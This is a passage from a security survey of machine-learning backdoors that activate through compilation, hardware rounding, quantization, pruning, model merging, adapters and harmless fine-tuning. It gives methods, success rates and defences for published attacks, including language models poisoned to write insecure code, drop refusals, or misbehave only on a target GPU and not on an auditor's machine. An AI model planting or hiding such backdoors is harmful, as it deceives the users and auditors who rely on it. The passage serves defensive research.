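In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that recognised the system's login program and added a backdoor to it. The compiler also recognised its own source code and tampered with new copies of itself in the same way, so a programmer could read all the source code without finding the backdoor. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues built a machine-learning version of the login attack. Their Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, explains that the compiler has to recognise what kind of model it is compiling, such as an image or text model, and use a suitable trigger.

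The researchers modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, so that it adds a trigger detector and a switch to each model. When the detector finds the trigger, the switch replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The detector and switch resemble the branch added by an architectural backdoor.

The trigger is a secret pattern of repetition in which some value must appear at certain positions and not at others. In an image, the pattern occupies a 10-by-10-pixel patch and changes colours by a single step, which people can't see. In text, it can lie in the gaps between repeats of a common word.

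The image pattern consists of 300 yes-or-no choices, so nobody could find it by trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The text pattern in the paper's example has seven gaps of up to nine positions each, so there are only 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possibilities. A defender who knew the design and could test a thousand inputs a second could try them all in about 80 minutes, though an attacker could prevent this with a longer pattern. Clifford and colleagues found no match for the text pattern in Wikipedia, so it is unlikely to appear by accident.

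ImpNet worked on 100% of triggered inputs and didn't reduce accuracy on clean ones. Both results follow from the design, because the detector checks for an exact pattern and the switch does nothing until the detector finds that pattern.

Checks on the training data, the weights and the architecture miss ImpNet because the attacker hasn't changed any of them. Retraining doesn't help, since the compiler adds the backdoor again the next time it runs. Some compiler tests make harmless changes to a model and check that the compiled versions still agree. ImpNet would pass these tests because both versions would contain the same backdoor.

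In principle, the backdoor is visible in the compiled program. When the researchers decompiled an infected language model, they found three additional functions. These added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line part of the program, which was several times that long in total. The functions' names gave clues to what they did, but an attacker who distributes compiled models could remove the names. In 2022, Clifford and colleagues considered detection generally intractable for anyone who didn't already know the attack, but that may no longer be true.

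The attacker could deliver ImpNet to a victim by publishing a precompiled model, supplying a tampered compiler or compilation service, or contributing malicious code to an open-source compiler. The last route depends on how carefully the project's maintainers review contributions.

### Weights that exploit an honest compiler

Chen and colleagues used the rounding differences that an unmodified compiler introduces. Their attack works at the model's first activation layer, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The attacker designs a trigger that produces unusually large values there, then sets a threshold between the value it produces in the original model and the slightly different value it produces in the compiled model.

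Suppose the trigger produces 4.999999 before compilation and 5.000001 afterwards, and the layer subtracts 5. The original model gets a negative number, which becomes zero. The compiled model gets a tiny positive number, and the attacker has trained the later layers to respond to it with the chosen answer.

The researchers tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as expected by chance. After compilation, the attack success rate was at least 99.88% in 32 of the 36 combinations of model, compiler and processor, and between 96.6% and 96.9% in the other four, all with the same model. The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 100%.

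Four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models about as normal as clean ones, but the backdoor wasn't active before compilation, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The attack also reduced clean accuracy, in the worst case to 90.1%, compared with 93.0% for an honestly trained model. A user who had only the attacker's version couldn't make that comparison.

The attacker doesn't always need to know which compiler the victim uses. In some models, a backdoor prepared for one compiler also worked with all the others, while in other models it mostly failed to transfer. The attack can also target a single setting. In one model, the backdoor had a success rate of 99.79% with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and stayed at chance level in the other five settings.

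The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading security conference, according to Columbia University's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*, so obscurity probably doesn't explain why ATLAS has no specific entry.

### Natural triggers in 100 public models

Chen and colleagues also looked for the same effect in models they had not altered. They took 100 of the most-downloaded image models on Hugging Face and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler. For each model, they started with random photographs and adjusted them until the model's two highest scores were almost tied. A tiny rounding difference can then change the model's answer.

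When the original and compiled models disagreed about an adjusted image, the researchers replaced its less important pixels with random values. They kept going as long as at least 80% of the resulting images still changed the prediction. The remaining pixels form a natural trigger, a pattern nobody planted that makes compilation change the model's answer. The researchers found natural triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

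This doesn't show that anyone attacked those 31 models. Every classifier is undecided about some inputs, and the researchers deliberately searched for such inputs. The triggers were also fairly large, and the researchers tested them surrounded by random pixels, so they are not like a small sticker that works on any photograph. Someone who controls that much of an image can often fool a classifier without using the compiler.

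### Follow-up attacks in 2026

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor activates only when the prompt contains a trigger and the model runs with optimisations. The researchers tested it on two-way decisions, such as whether a treatment was safe. The average success rate was 85.1% with PyTorch's compiler, but fell to 55.3% when they moved the same models to the vLLM server.

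Those success rates can overstate the attack's effect, because some models gave the attacker's answer without any tampering. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B did so for every triggered medical question. Comparing the attacked model with and without optimisation gives better evidence. After the attack, Llama-3.2-1B gave the safe answer to 84% of triggered questions when unoptimised and to none when optimised.

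Rounding also varies between chips. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) computed a sum that should equal 1 and got 0.99999994 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.99999905 on another. They used such differences to make image classifiers mislabel a chosen picture on one GPU but not on another. The attack worked reliably for a single picture, but its success rate dropped as they added more, and it was ineffective with five.

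In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise the platform it was running on from rounding errors in its own computations, so the attack needs no trigger in the input. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the model wrote insecure code 49.0% of the time on the target GPU and 15.7% of the time on the GPU that stood in for an auditor's machine. The rate was 11.8% before they added the malicious behaviour.

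| Attack | What the attacker controls | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford and colleagues (ImpNet) | The compiler or the compiled file | A trigger in the input |
| Chen and colleagues | The published weights | Compilation and a trigger |
| Wang and colleagues | The published weights | Optimised execution and a trigger |
| Möller and colleagues | The published weights | A particular GPU, for inputs chosen in advance |
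| Loose and colleagues | The published weights | A particular platform, for ordinary requests |

An attacker who controls only the weights needs access to a suitable compiler or chip to prepare the model, and has to guess which one the victim will use. With ImpNet, the attacker doesn't need to see the victim's model, but has to trick the victim into using malicious software or a compiled file.

In ATLAS, ImpNet fits the AI Software entry, but the other four attacks fit better under Poison AI Model because the tools they use are genuine. A team that followed the AI Software entry and verified its compiler would find nothing wrong and could still activate one of these four backdoors.

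### Defences and what they miss

**Testing the compiled model** on the hardware that will run it is the most direct defence. It should expose an attack like FloatDoor, since a tester would see insecure code much more often without having to guess a trigger. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the backdoor is active in the compiled model, so detectors can look for it there, although some need information that a compiled program doesn't provide. Testing is unlikely to find ImpNet's image trigger or the particular pictures chosen by the attacker in the work by Möller and colleagues.

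In a **reproducible build**, several parties compile the same source independently and check that they get identical files. This could expose a tampered compiler that only one of them used, or a compiled model that doesn't match its published source. It would miss malicious code in the compiler's public source, as well as weights designed so that an honest compiler introduces the backdoor, because everybody would build the same backdoored model.

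Reading the compiler's source could catch malicious code contributed to it. Clifford and colleagues warn that few teams now read every line, and that automated tools would probably miss such code because it contains no conventional bug. Comparing graphs, which Childress and colleagues also recommend for compiler backdoors, might reveal the extra operations that ImpNet adds, but the attacks that exploit rounding don't add any.

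A company could also **compare compilers** by building the model with two of them and checking that the answers agree. A single check before deployment catches a backdoor only if the test inputs include the trigger. To catch triggers later, the company would have to run both versions on every request, which roughly doubles the computation. The attacker would then have to compromise both compilers or design weights that work with both. Clifford and colleagues suggest running one version twice instead, adding slight noise to the input the second time, but an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

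Using more precise arithmetic shrinks the rounding differences, but it has had mixed results as a defence. In Loose and colleagues' tests, it disabled a harmless version of their attack, but they didn't report testing it on the version that wrote insecure code. Möller and colleagues' backdoors worked at full 32-bit precision. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate was still 77.1%, though the models also began to misbehave when unoptimised, which would make an audit more likely to catch them.

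Chen and colleagues don't mention a response from the compilers' developers. There is no single bug for the developers to fix, because the rounding differences come from the same reordering that makes compiled models fast. Existing tools for formally verifying compilers check for logical errors, not rounding differences.

Fine-tuning on clean data before compilation has worked better against malicious weights. It cut the attack success rate to 2% or less in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and a single training step cut it to 6% or less in Möller and colleagues' experiments. The success rate of Chen and colleagues' attack fell from about 100% to between 5% and 24% on three models, which was still above chance. The company in our example fine-tunes its model on its own emails, so it may already have some protection against these attacks. But fine-tuning doesn't protect it against a malicious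 compiler, so it would still need to know where its compiler came from and who reviews the code.

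## Experiments on backdoors that activate when a model is compressed

Researchers first demonstrated compression-activated backdoors on image classifiers in 2021 and have since reproduced them on language models in widely used compression formats. Testing the compressed model would catch many of these attacks, but probably not those that also need a trigger in the input.

### How two different models become the same model

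Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Every weight from 0.25 up to 0.35 then becomes 0.3, and the compressed model keeps no record of where in that range the original weight lay. Now take a toy model that adds up ten weights and misbehaves if the total is above 2.8:

| Version | Each weight | Total | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first version | 0.30 | 3.0 | Misbehaves |
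| Published version | 0.26 | 2.6 | Behaves well |
| Published version after compression | 0.30 | 3.0 | Misbehaves |

The attacker lowered each weight by 0.04, which was enough to remove the backdoor from the full-precision model but too little to affect the compressed one. When compression rounds weights more coarsely, the attacker can change them more without affecting the compressed model.

Three groups published attacks of this kind in 2021. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues adapted a training method meant to make models resilient to rounding errors so that it made those errors harmful. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues attacked models compressed with two commercial tools, TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. Their attack success rate was close to 100% after compression, and the detectors they tried didn't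 find the dormant backdoor in the full-precision model. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues reported success rates above 90% in most settings, both for quantization and for pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights. As a simple defence, they proposed testing the model in the form in which it will run.

These early backdoors activated only if someone had compressed the model and the input contained a trigger. Most of the later attacks on language models require only compression.

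### Language models that change after quantization

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, brought the attack to language models. It has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes an ordinary model until it misbehaves both at full precision and when compressed.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out the range of values that round to the same compressed value.
3. The attacker trains the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight inside its range.

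The researchers targeted LLM.int8(), which stores weights in 8 bits, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4. Popular software includes all three methods, which are quick enough for users to run themselves. Each method splits the weights into blocks and uses the largest weight in each block to set that block's grid. If the attacker leaves that weight unchanged, the ranges for the others are exact, and the third stage can't change the compressed model. An attacker who keeps each weight within the ranges for all three methods can target them all with one published file.

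| Measure | Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions without a detected vulnerability | StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% to 7.2% |
| Code completions without a detected vulnerability | Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9% to 22.2% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9% to 39.1% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9% to 74.7% |

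The code tests covered only the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the researchers had trained the models to produce. StarCoder's 2.8% is therefore the share of its code that was secure in those tests, not in everything it wrote. At full precision, both attacked models in the table wrote safer code than the originals, so a careful user comparing them might well have picked the backdoored version.

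The attack requires keeping the model's weights within the ranges. When the researchers trained the bad behaviour out of another model without restricting its weights, the compressed version lost the behaviour too.

The largest model in these experiments had only 7 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the computing power for much bigger ones. Later attacks on small models have been stronger. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared the 2024 attack with one from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026). On the compressed Gemma-2-2B, the older attack put the attacker's chosen word in 38% of answers and the newer one in 99%.

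### Files that somebody else has compressed

Many people download a GGUF file that somebody else has quantized and run it with a program such as ollama or llama.cpp. The most widely used GGUF formats, called k-quants, search for the grid that gives each block of weights the smallest overall error. Every weight in a block can influence that grid, so an attacker can't calculate exact ranges.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that an attack can work with only approximate ranges for how far each weight can move without changing the compressed model. In the basic version, a weight may move only towards its own rounded value, which usually leaves the compressed model much the same. In tests on Llama 3.1-8B in a common 4-bit format, compression cut the share of code completions with no detected vulnerability from 99.9% to 20.0%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from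 1.4% to 24.2%, and mentions of McDonald's from 0.6% to 86.9%.

A single published model could also carry the attack in nine GGUF formats at once, though less reliably. Between 23.9% and 85.9% of its answers mentioned McDonald's, depending on the format.

In another experiment, the researchers altered models so that they would stop refusing harmful requests once compressed. At full precision, the attacked Llama 3.2-3B complied with none of the test requests, while the original complied with 10.3%. After compression, the attacked model complied with 75.0%.

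The person who compresses a GGUF file may be honest. Our example company could download the file from a reputable intermediary, confirm that its checksum matches, and still run a backdoored model, even though neither the company nor the intermediary knowingly tampered with it.

### Pruning

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Suppose the large weights in the toy model add up to 3.0, and several tiny negative weights bring the total down to 2.6. The model behaves well until pruning removes the tiny weights and the total returns to 3.0.

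In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) hid bad behaviour in language models so that pruning would activate it. They trained the behaviour into weights that pruning would probably keep, then cancelled it out with weights that pruning would probably remove. The attacker doesn't know which pruning method a user will choose, but the common methods largely rank the same weights as important. In most cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights hiding the behaviour.

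Before pruning, the attacked Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests. Removing half its weights raised the rate to 93.0% with a pruning method called Wanda and to 86.7% with another called SparseGPT. Pruning alone explains a small part of the increase, because the original model's rate also rose, from 7.7% to 22.0% with Wanda and 17.3% with SparseGPT. Results varied more for other behaviours. Llama 3.1-8B mentioned McDonald's in 98.8% of answers after Wanda removed half its weights, but in only 4.7% under one SparseGPT setting.

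SparseGPT and Wanda both use sample text to judge which weights matter. When the sample was harmful requests paired with refusals, Qwen's compliance with such requests after SparseGPT pruning fell from 86.7% to 3.7%, and its score on general benchmarks fell by 3.4 points. With Wanda, compliance stayed at 90.3%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on a mixture of general and safety examples worked better, bringing compliance close to zero within five training steps. General examples alone did not help, so the user would have to guess what kind of misbehaviour to train against.

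### Tampering with the compression software

An attacker who can alter the compression software can plant a backdoor without changing the published model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious code that chooses whether to round the model's weights up or down. Ordinary rounding turns 0.34 into 0.3, but the malicious code may turn it into 0.4 if that strengthens the backdoor and does little harm to accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The code uses the small set of sample inputs that users normally supply for compression.

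The original model contains no backdoor, so even a perfect inspection of it would not find one. The attack resembles ImpNet, the malicious compiler, in this respect, and it fits the same general ATLAS entry, AI Software. The attack also needs a trigger in the input.

| Image classifier | Bits | Clean accuracy, honest compression | Clean accuracy, malicious compression | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
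| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 4 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 8 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| VGG-16, 100 classes | 4 | 64.1% | 63.2% | 100% |
| VGG-16, 100 classes | 8 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 83.6% |
| Vision transformer, 10 classes | 4 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 99.99% |
| Vision transformer, 10 classes | 8 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

The attack is generally weaker with 8 bits because the grid is finer, so rounding a weight the wrong way changes it less. The vision transformer was vulnerable at both sizes.

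One detector, which tries to reconstruct a model's trigger, flagged seven of nine backdoored classifiers. It flagged none after Chen, Zhang and colleagues redesigned the triggers to evade it.

They suggest that a defender who has kept the original model could compare its weights with the compressed ones, but they don't report testing this. Rounding to the nearest value never moves a weight by more than half a step, which is 0.05 in our example, so a change from 0.34 to 0.4 would stand out. However, some legitimate methods don't always round to the nearest value either, because rounding some weights the other way preserves accuracy. It may be easier to compress the original again with a trusted copy of the software and see whether the results match.

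### Which behaviours a test after compression would catch

Researchers call all of these attacks backdoors, but some cause harm on every kind of input once the model is compressed, while others also need a particular input. *Mind the Gap* describes quantization itself as the trigger. Defenders need to distinguish the two kinds because running any test on the compressed model activates the first, but the second activates only if the test set includes the right input.

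| Behaviour after compression | Input it needs | Would a test of the compressed model catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary requests or inserts a brand name | None in particular | Yes, with a small sample of ordinary requests |
| Writes insecure code | A request for code | Yes, if the tester checks the code for vulnerabilities |
| Complies with harmful requests | A harmful request | Yes, if the tester repeats the safety tests |
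| Makes wrong decisions about one subject | An input on that subject | Only if the test covers the subject well |
| Gives the attacker's answer to a triggered input | The attacker's trigger | Probably not |

The behavior in the first row takes very little testing to detect. If a compressed model refuses 24.2% of ordinary requests, the chance that it refuses none of 20 is 0.758²⁰, or about 0.4%.

Rerunning a general benchmark is not enough to detect the backdoors in the next two rows. When Llama 3.1-8B began writing insecure code after 4-bit compression, its score on a standard programming test fell only from 39.1% to 36.5%. Most teams would attribute such a small drop to the normal effects of compression. They would need to repeat their security and safety tests as well as their accuracy tests.

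Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack of the fourth kind in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. Their attacker publishes only an adapter and cannot alter the base model. The adapter works properly until the user compresses the base model. The adapter might then label requests about one restricted subject as safe while moderating everything else correctly. If that subject made up 1% of the test set, getting every case wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

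To catch this, Li and colleagues propose running the same inputs through the adapter before and after compression, checking both sets of decisions against the correct answers, and looking for new errors within each group of inputs. The company would have to repeat the check whenever it changed its compression settings.

Triggered backdoors are much harder to catch because, as with BadNets, ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger.

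A company that uses one compression format needs one more round of tests to check a model after compressing it. A model-sharing site would have to test each model in many formats. Egashira and colleagues recommended in 2024 that sites do this, and said that none did at the time.

### Adding noise before quantizing

A defender can also add small random numbers to the weights before compressing them. In the toy model, noise of −0.02 would turn a published weight of 0.26 into 0.24, which rounds to 0.2 instead of the 0.3 the attacker wanted. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* reports how this worked on the attacked Phi-2 with 8-bit compression:

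| Noise level (standard deviation) | Completions without a detected vulnerability | Programming test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The right amount of noise removed the attack with almost no damage to the model, but a tenth of that amount left most of the attack in place, and ten times that amount ruined the model. The right amount also varies between models. For Llama 3.1-8B, a level of 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 did noticeable damage. The researchers could find the best level by checking when the attack disappeared, but a company that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor can't run that check.

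Even well-chosen noise doesn't always work. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) tested several defences on MobileNetV2, a small image classifier. Noise cut the success rate of one attack on 8-bit compression from 97.3% to 5.8%, but cut that of a different attack on 4-bit compression only from 97.9% to 93.3%. EFRAP, a defence that changes how individual weights round, reduced the second attack's success rate to 1.5%.

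### Choosing another compression method

An attacker who prepares a model for one compression method may fail if the user picks another. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an attack on language-model agents. The attack succeeded 87% of the time with a compression method called AWQ and never with another called GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately on a fixed grid, so the small changes that hide the backdoor stay within ranges that round to the same values. GPTQ passes each weight's rounding error on to weights it hasn't rounded yet, so those changes also alter how later weights round.

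But GPTQ isn't a reliable defence. In the *AGENTQ* experiments, the attacker's first version of the model, which misbehaved openly, still misbehaved after GPTQ. Only the step meant to hide the misbehaviour had failed, and a better one might succeed. The attack in *Mind the Gap* already had some success against GPTQ. On a small Qwen model, it cut the share of completions with no detected vulnerability from 96.0% to 42.6%, though it had little success inserting the brand name.

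A newer attack, published by Zhan and colleagues in 2026, uses a few unusually large weights, called outliers. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and the grid has steps of 0.1. If the attacker adds a weight of 8, the steps grow to 1, and a weight of 0.3 now rounds to zero. The attacker can thus make quantization delete weights, much as pruning does. Li and colleagues report that outlier-based attacks work across AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF, so switching between these methods may not help.

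### Repairing the compressed model

Seo and colleagues tested several defences against the outlier attack, in eight settings where it worked:

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Noise at 0.001 | 58.7% |
| QVec (moves weights against the change that quantization causes) | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard (recalculates how each weight rounds) | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 6.9% |
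| ReQOR, full correction | 0.3% |

Noise and QuantGuard had both worked well against most of the earlier attacks. QuantGuard probably fails here because it only chooses between points on a grid that the outliers have distorted.

ReQOR, a defense against these backdoors, runs 50 harmless prompts through the compressed model and compares each layer's output with what the full-precision layer would have produced from the same input. It then adds a small correction for the largest differences. The defender doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor or what the backdoor does. In tests by ReQOR's developers against three earlier attacks, the full correction brought the average attack success rate below 4% in most settings, and the worst case was 11.3%.

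The correction takes up some of the memory that compression saved. Four models averaged 9.74 GiB at full precision and 2.81 GiB compressed. The small correction raised the compressed average to 2.90 GiB, and the full correction raised it to 4.90 GiB.

ReQOR treats the full-precision model as a trustworthy reference, so it would also restore any backdoor already active in that model. Seo and colleagues also haven't tested it against an attacker who expects it and designs a model whose layers barely change on harmless prompts.

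## Experiments on backdoors that activate when models are merged or fine-tuned

Merging and fine-tuning, like compression, can activate a dormant backdoor. Researchers have built pairs of models that misbehave only after someone merges them, and models that misbehave only after a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. In the best-known attack on merging, however, the backdoor already works before the merge. A defender could in principle find that backdoor by testing the downloaded model, while the others are still dormant at that stage.

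### Why merging weakens an ordinary backdoor

A common way to merge models is task arithmetic, introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). It combines models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base model:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (sum of each model's differences from the base)

The coefficient λ sets how much of each model's training reaches the merged model, and a typical value is 0.3. Suppose a backdoor depends on a single weight, which is 0.5 in the base model, and works only when that weight is above 1. The attacker trains it up to 1.5, and the other models leave it at 0.5. After merging, the weight is

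0.5 + 0.3 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.8

and the backdoor no longer works. Merging dilutes useful skills too, but the base model probably has some of each skill already, while it has none of the backdoor.

An attacker could compensate by exaggerating the malicious change. Raising the weight to 2.5 would leave it at 1.1 after merging. *LoBAM* (2024) describes a similar attack that amplifies the parts of the weights responsible for the backdoor.

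### One malicious contributor

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that avoids the dilution without requiring the attacker to know λ. The attacker contributes one image classifier to a merge of six and doesn't know the other tasks, the merging method or the coefficients.

The researchers looked for a trigger that works whether λ, the weight given to the attacker's model in the merge, is 0 or 1. At 0, nothing from the attacker's model reaches the merged model, so the trigger has to be a pattern that already fools the base model. At 1, the attacker's own training can make the trigger work. A trigger that worked at both values sometimes failed in between, so the researchers also trained on mixtures of the two cases.

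The attacker can target their own model's task or another contributor's. In one test, the attacker contributed a classifier for everyday objects and another contributor supplied a car classifier. The trigger made the merged model label other cars as an Acura RL. The attacker needed the name of the target class and five pictures of it for this attack.

| Merging method | BadNets, attacker's own task | BadMerging, attacker's own task | BadMerging, another contributor's task |
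|---|---|---|---|
| None (before merging) | 100% | 100% | not applicable |
| Task arithmetic | 5.0% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Ties | 2.0% | 99.3% | 90.3% |
| RegMean | 1.2% | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| AdaMerging | 3.8% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Surgery | 1.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |

The trigger covered 1% of the image when the attack targeted the attacker's own task and 1.5% when it targeted another contributor's task. After merging with task arithmetic, average clean accuracy was 76.4% with the backdoor and 76.5% without it. The attack was somewhat weaker on a larger model, where its success rate against another contributor's task fell to 79.0% when the models were merged with RegMean.

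Some of this success comes from the trigger alone, because a pattern that fools the base model also fools many models built from it. In the car test with task arithmetic, the trigger succeeded on 48.4% of images without the backdoor training.

Zhang and colleagues tried four defences. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, rated both the attacker's model and the merged model as normal. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that matter little for ordinary inputs, lowered the attack success rate by at most about 11 percentage points and cut accuracy on the attacked task to below 50%. Scale-up, which checks each input as it arrives, did better but missed about 43% of triggered images on average when set to wrongly flag 10% of clean ones.

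In the first row of the table, the attacker's model responds to the trigger every time before anyone merges it, so merging doesn't activate this backdoor. ATLAS's Poison AI Model entry therefore covers it about as well as any other backdoored download. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) reports a similar attack on language models, in which one malicious model passes its backdoor to whatever the user merges it with.

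### Models that become harmful only in combination

Two safe models can produce an unsafe one because averaging their weights doesn't average their behaviour. Imagine a toy model that refuses harmful requests only if two of its weights are at least 1 apart:

| Model | First weight | Second weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model A | 3 | 1 | Refuses |
| Attacker's model B | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
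| Average of A and B | 2 | 2 | Complies |

In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained groups of models to have a triggered backdoor that activates when they are merged. They repeatedly merged the models during training, teaching the merged model to respond to the trigger and the separate models not to. The attack success rate was no better than chance before merging and nearly 100% afterwards.

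Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers, text classifiers and two language models with 7 billion parameters, using four merging methods. They report that the backdoor also worked when the user added other models to the merge, and that existing detectors mostly failed to detect problems in the separate models. They recommend checking the merged model.

The attacker has to get the victim to merge at least two of the attacker's models, perhaps by advertising them as a set. This is much harder than in BadMerging, where one model is enough.

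*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* describes an attack that also needs two malicious models but no trigger. Each model contains the same harmful change plus a second change that hides it. The two hiding changes are equal and opposite, so averaging cancels them, as in the toy example. The researchers measured how often each model answered harmful requests:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
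|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| First model, altered | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second model, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Second model, altered | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Originals merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Altered models merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Both altered Llama 2 models answered more than three times as many harmful requests as before, although the paper describes the altered models as about as safe as the originals. That description is true of the two Mistral models, but their scores on a general knowledge test fell from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%. In all three families, a user who compared the downloads with the originals would have had some reason for suspicion.

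The attack's success also depends on how the user merges the models. It worked best when the user applied the models' combined changes at full strength, and had little effect at 40% strength or less. When one of the Mistral models made up 90% of the merge, the merged model answered 46.9% of harmful requests.

The researchers also tried a defence that adjusts the merge to preserve safety. It gave almost all the weight to one of the two models, which they count as a failure. But the merged model should then behave much like that one, so the defence may have prevented most of the harm. The user would lose the other model's skills, which were the reason for merging.

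### Malicious adapters

Many users merge an adapter into a model instead of merging whole models. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. Storing the full change to a 4,000 by 4,000 table would take 16 million numbers, while a typical adapter might take 64,000.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) considers a user who downloads one adapter, merges it into the intended base model and deploys the result. This merge only installs the adapter. It normally applies the adapter's whole change, with no other models to dilute the backdoor.

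Dilution is again a problem for the attacker when a user combines several adapters. *LoRATK* (2024) merged a clean mathematics adapter with a backdoored coding adapter, and the backdoor's content appeared in 55% of tests, compared with none when both adapters were clean.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a stronger version that avoids the overlap. The user's adapter changed only the transformer's attention layers, which relate words to each other, and the attacker's changed only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. After merging, a small Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while its accuracy on the user's task changed by no more than about one percentage point. The same test on a small Llama model revealed little, because that model refused almost nothing even before the attack.

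An attacker can start from someone else's adapter instead of building a useful one from scratch. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attacker who generates synthetic examples of the adapter's task, trains a poisoned copy and merges it with the original to keep the adapter useful.

Image generators are exposed in the same way. According to *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), a popular adapter on a sharing site such as Civitai can get hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, and most such sites have no dedicated check for backdoored adapters.

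### Behaviour that appears after harmless fine-tuning

Since at least 2019, researchers have studied image classifiers whose backdoors need fine-tuning to work. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. Most of their experiments involve no trigger, so fine-tuning alone activates the backdoor.

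The attacker repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning run and adjusts the original weights so that the bad behaviour appears after the run but not before it. The training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

loss = difference from a well-behaved model now + failure to misbehave after simulated fine-tuning + failure to misbehave after random noise

The attacker adds the noise because they can't predict exactly how a user's fine-tuning will change the weights. A model that misbehaves after many different small changes is more likely to misbehave after the user's fine-tuning.

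The researchers then fine-tuned the attacked models for 2,000 steps on public datasets:

| Behaviour and model | Before | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions McDonald's, attacked Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Answers harmful requests, attacked Llama 3.2-3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
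| Answers harmful requests, original Llama 3.2-3B | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Refuses ordinary requests, attacked Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | not reported |

The original Llama model also became less safe, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards even without an attack. The attack's effect is the difference between the two Llama rows, which is still large. Fine-tuning on general instructions prevented the McDonald's behaviour, probably because it teaches the model to answer similar requests normally.

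The attacker doesn't need to know the user's data, and guessing it correctly made the attack less effective. After the user trained on medical questions, 2.1% of answers mentioned McDonald's if the attacker's simulation had also used medical questions, compared with 40.1% if it had used a general dataset.

The user's training settings matter much more. The next table shows how often an attacked Llama 3.2-1B mentioned McDonald's when the researchers changed one setting at a time:

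| User's setting | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Gradual warm-up at the start of training | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA instead of training every weight | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
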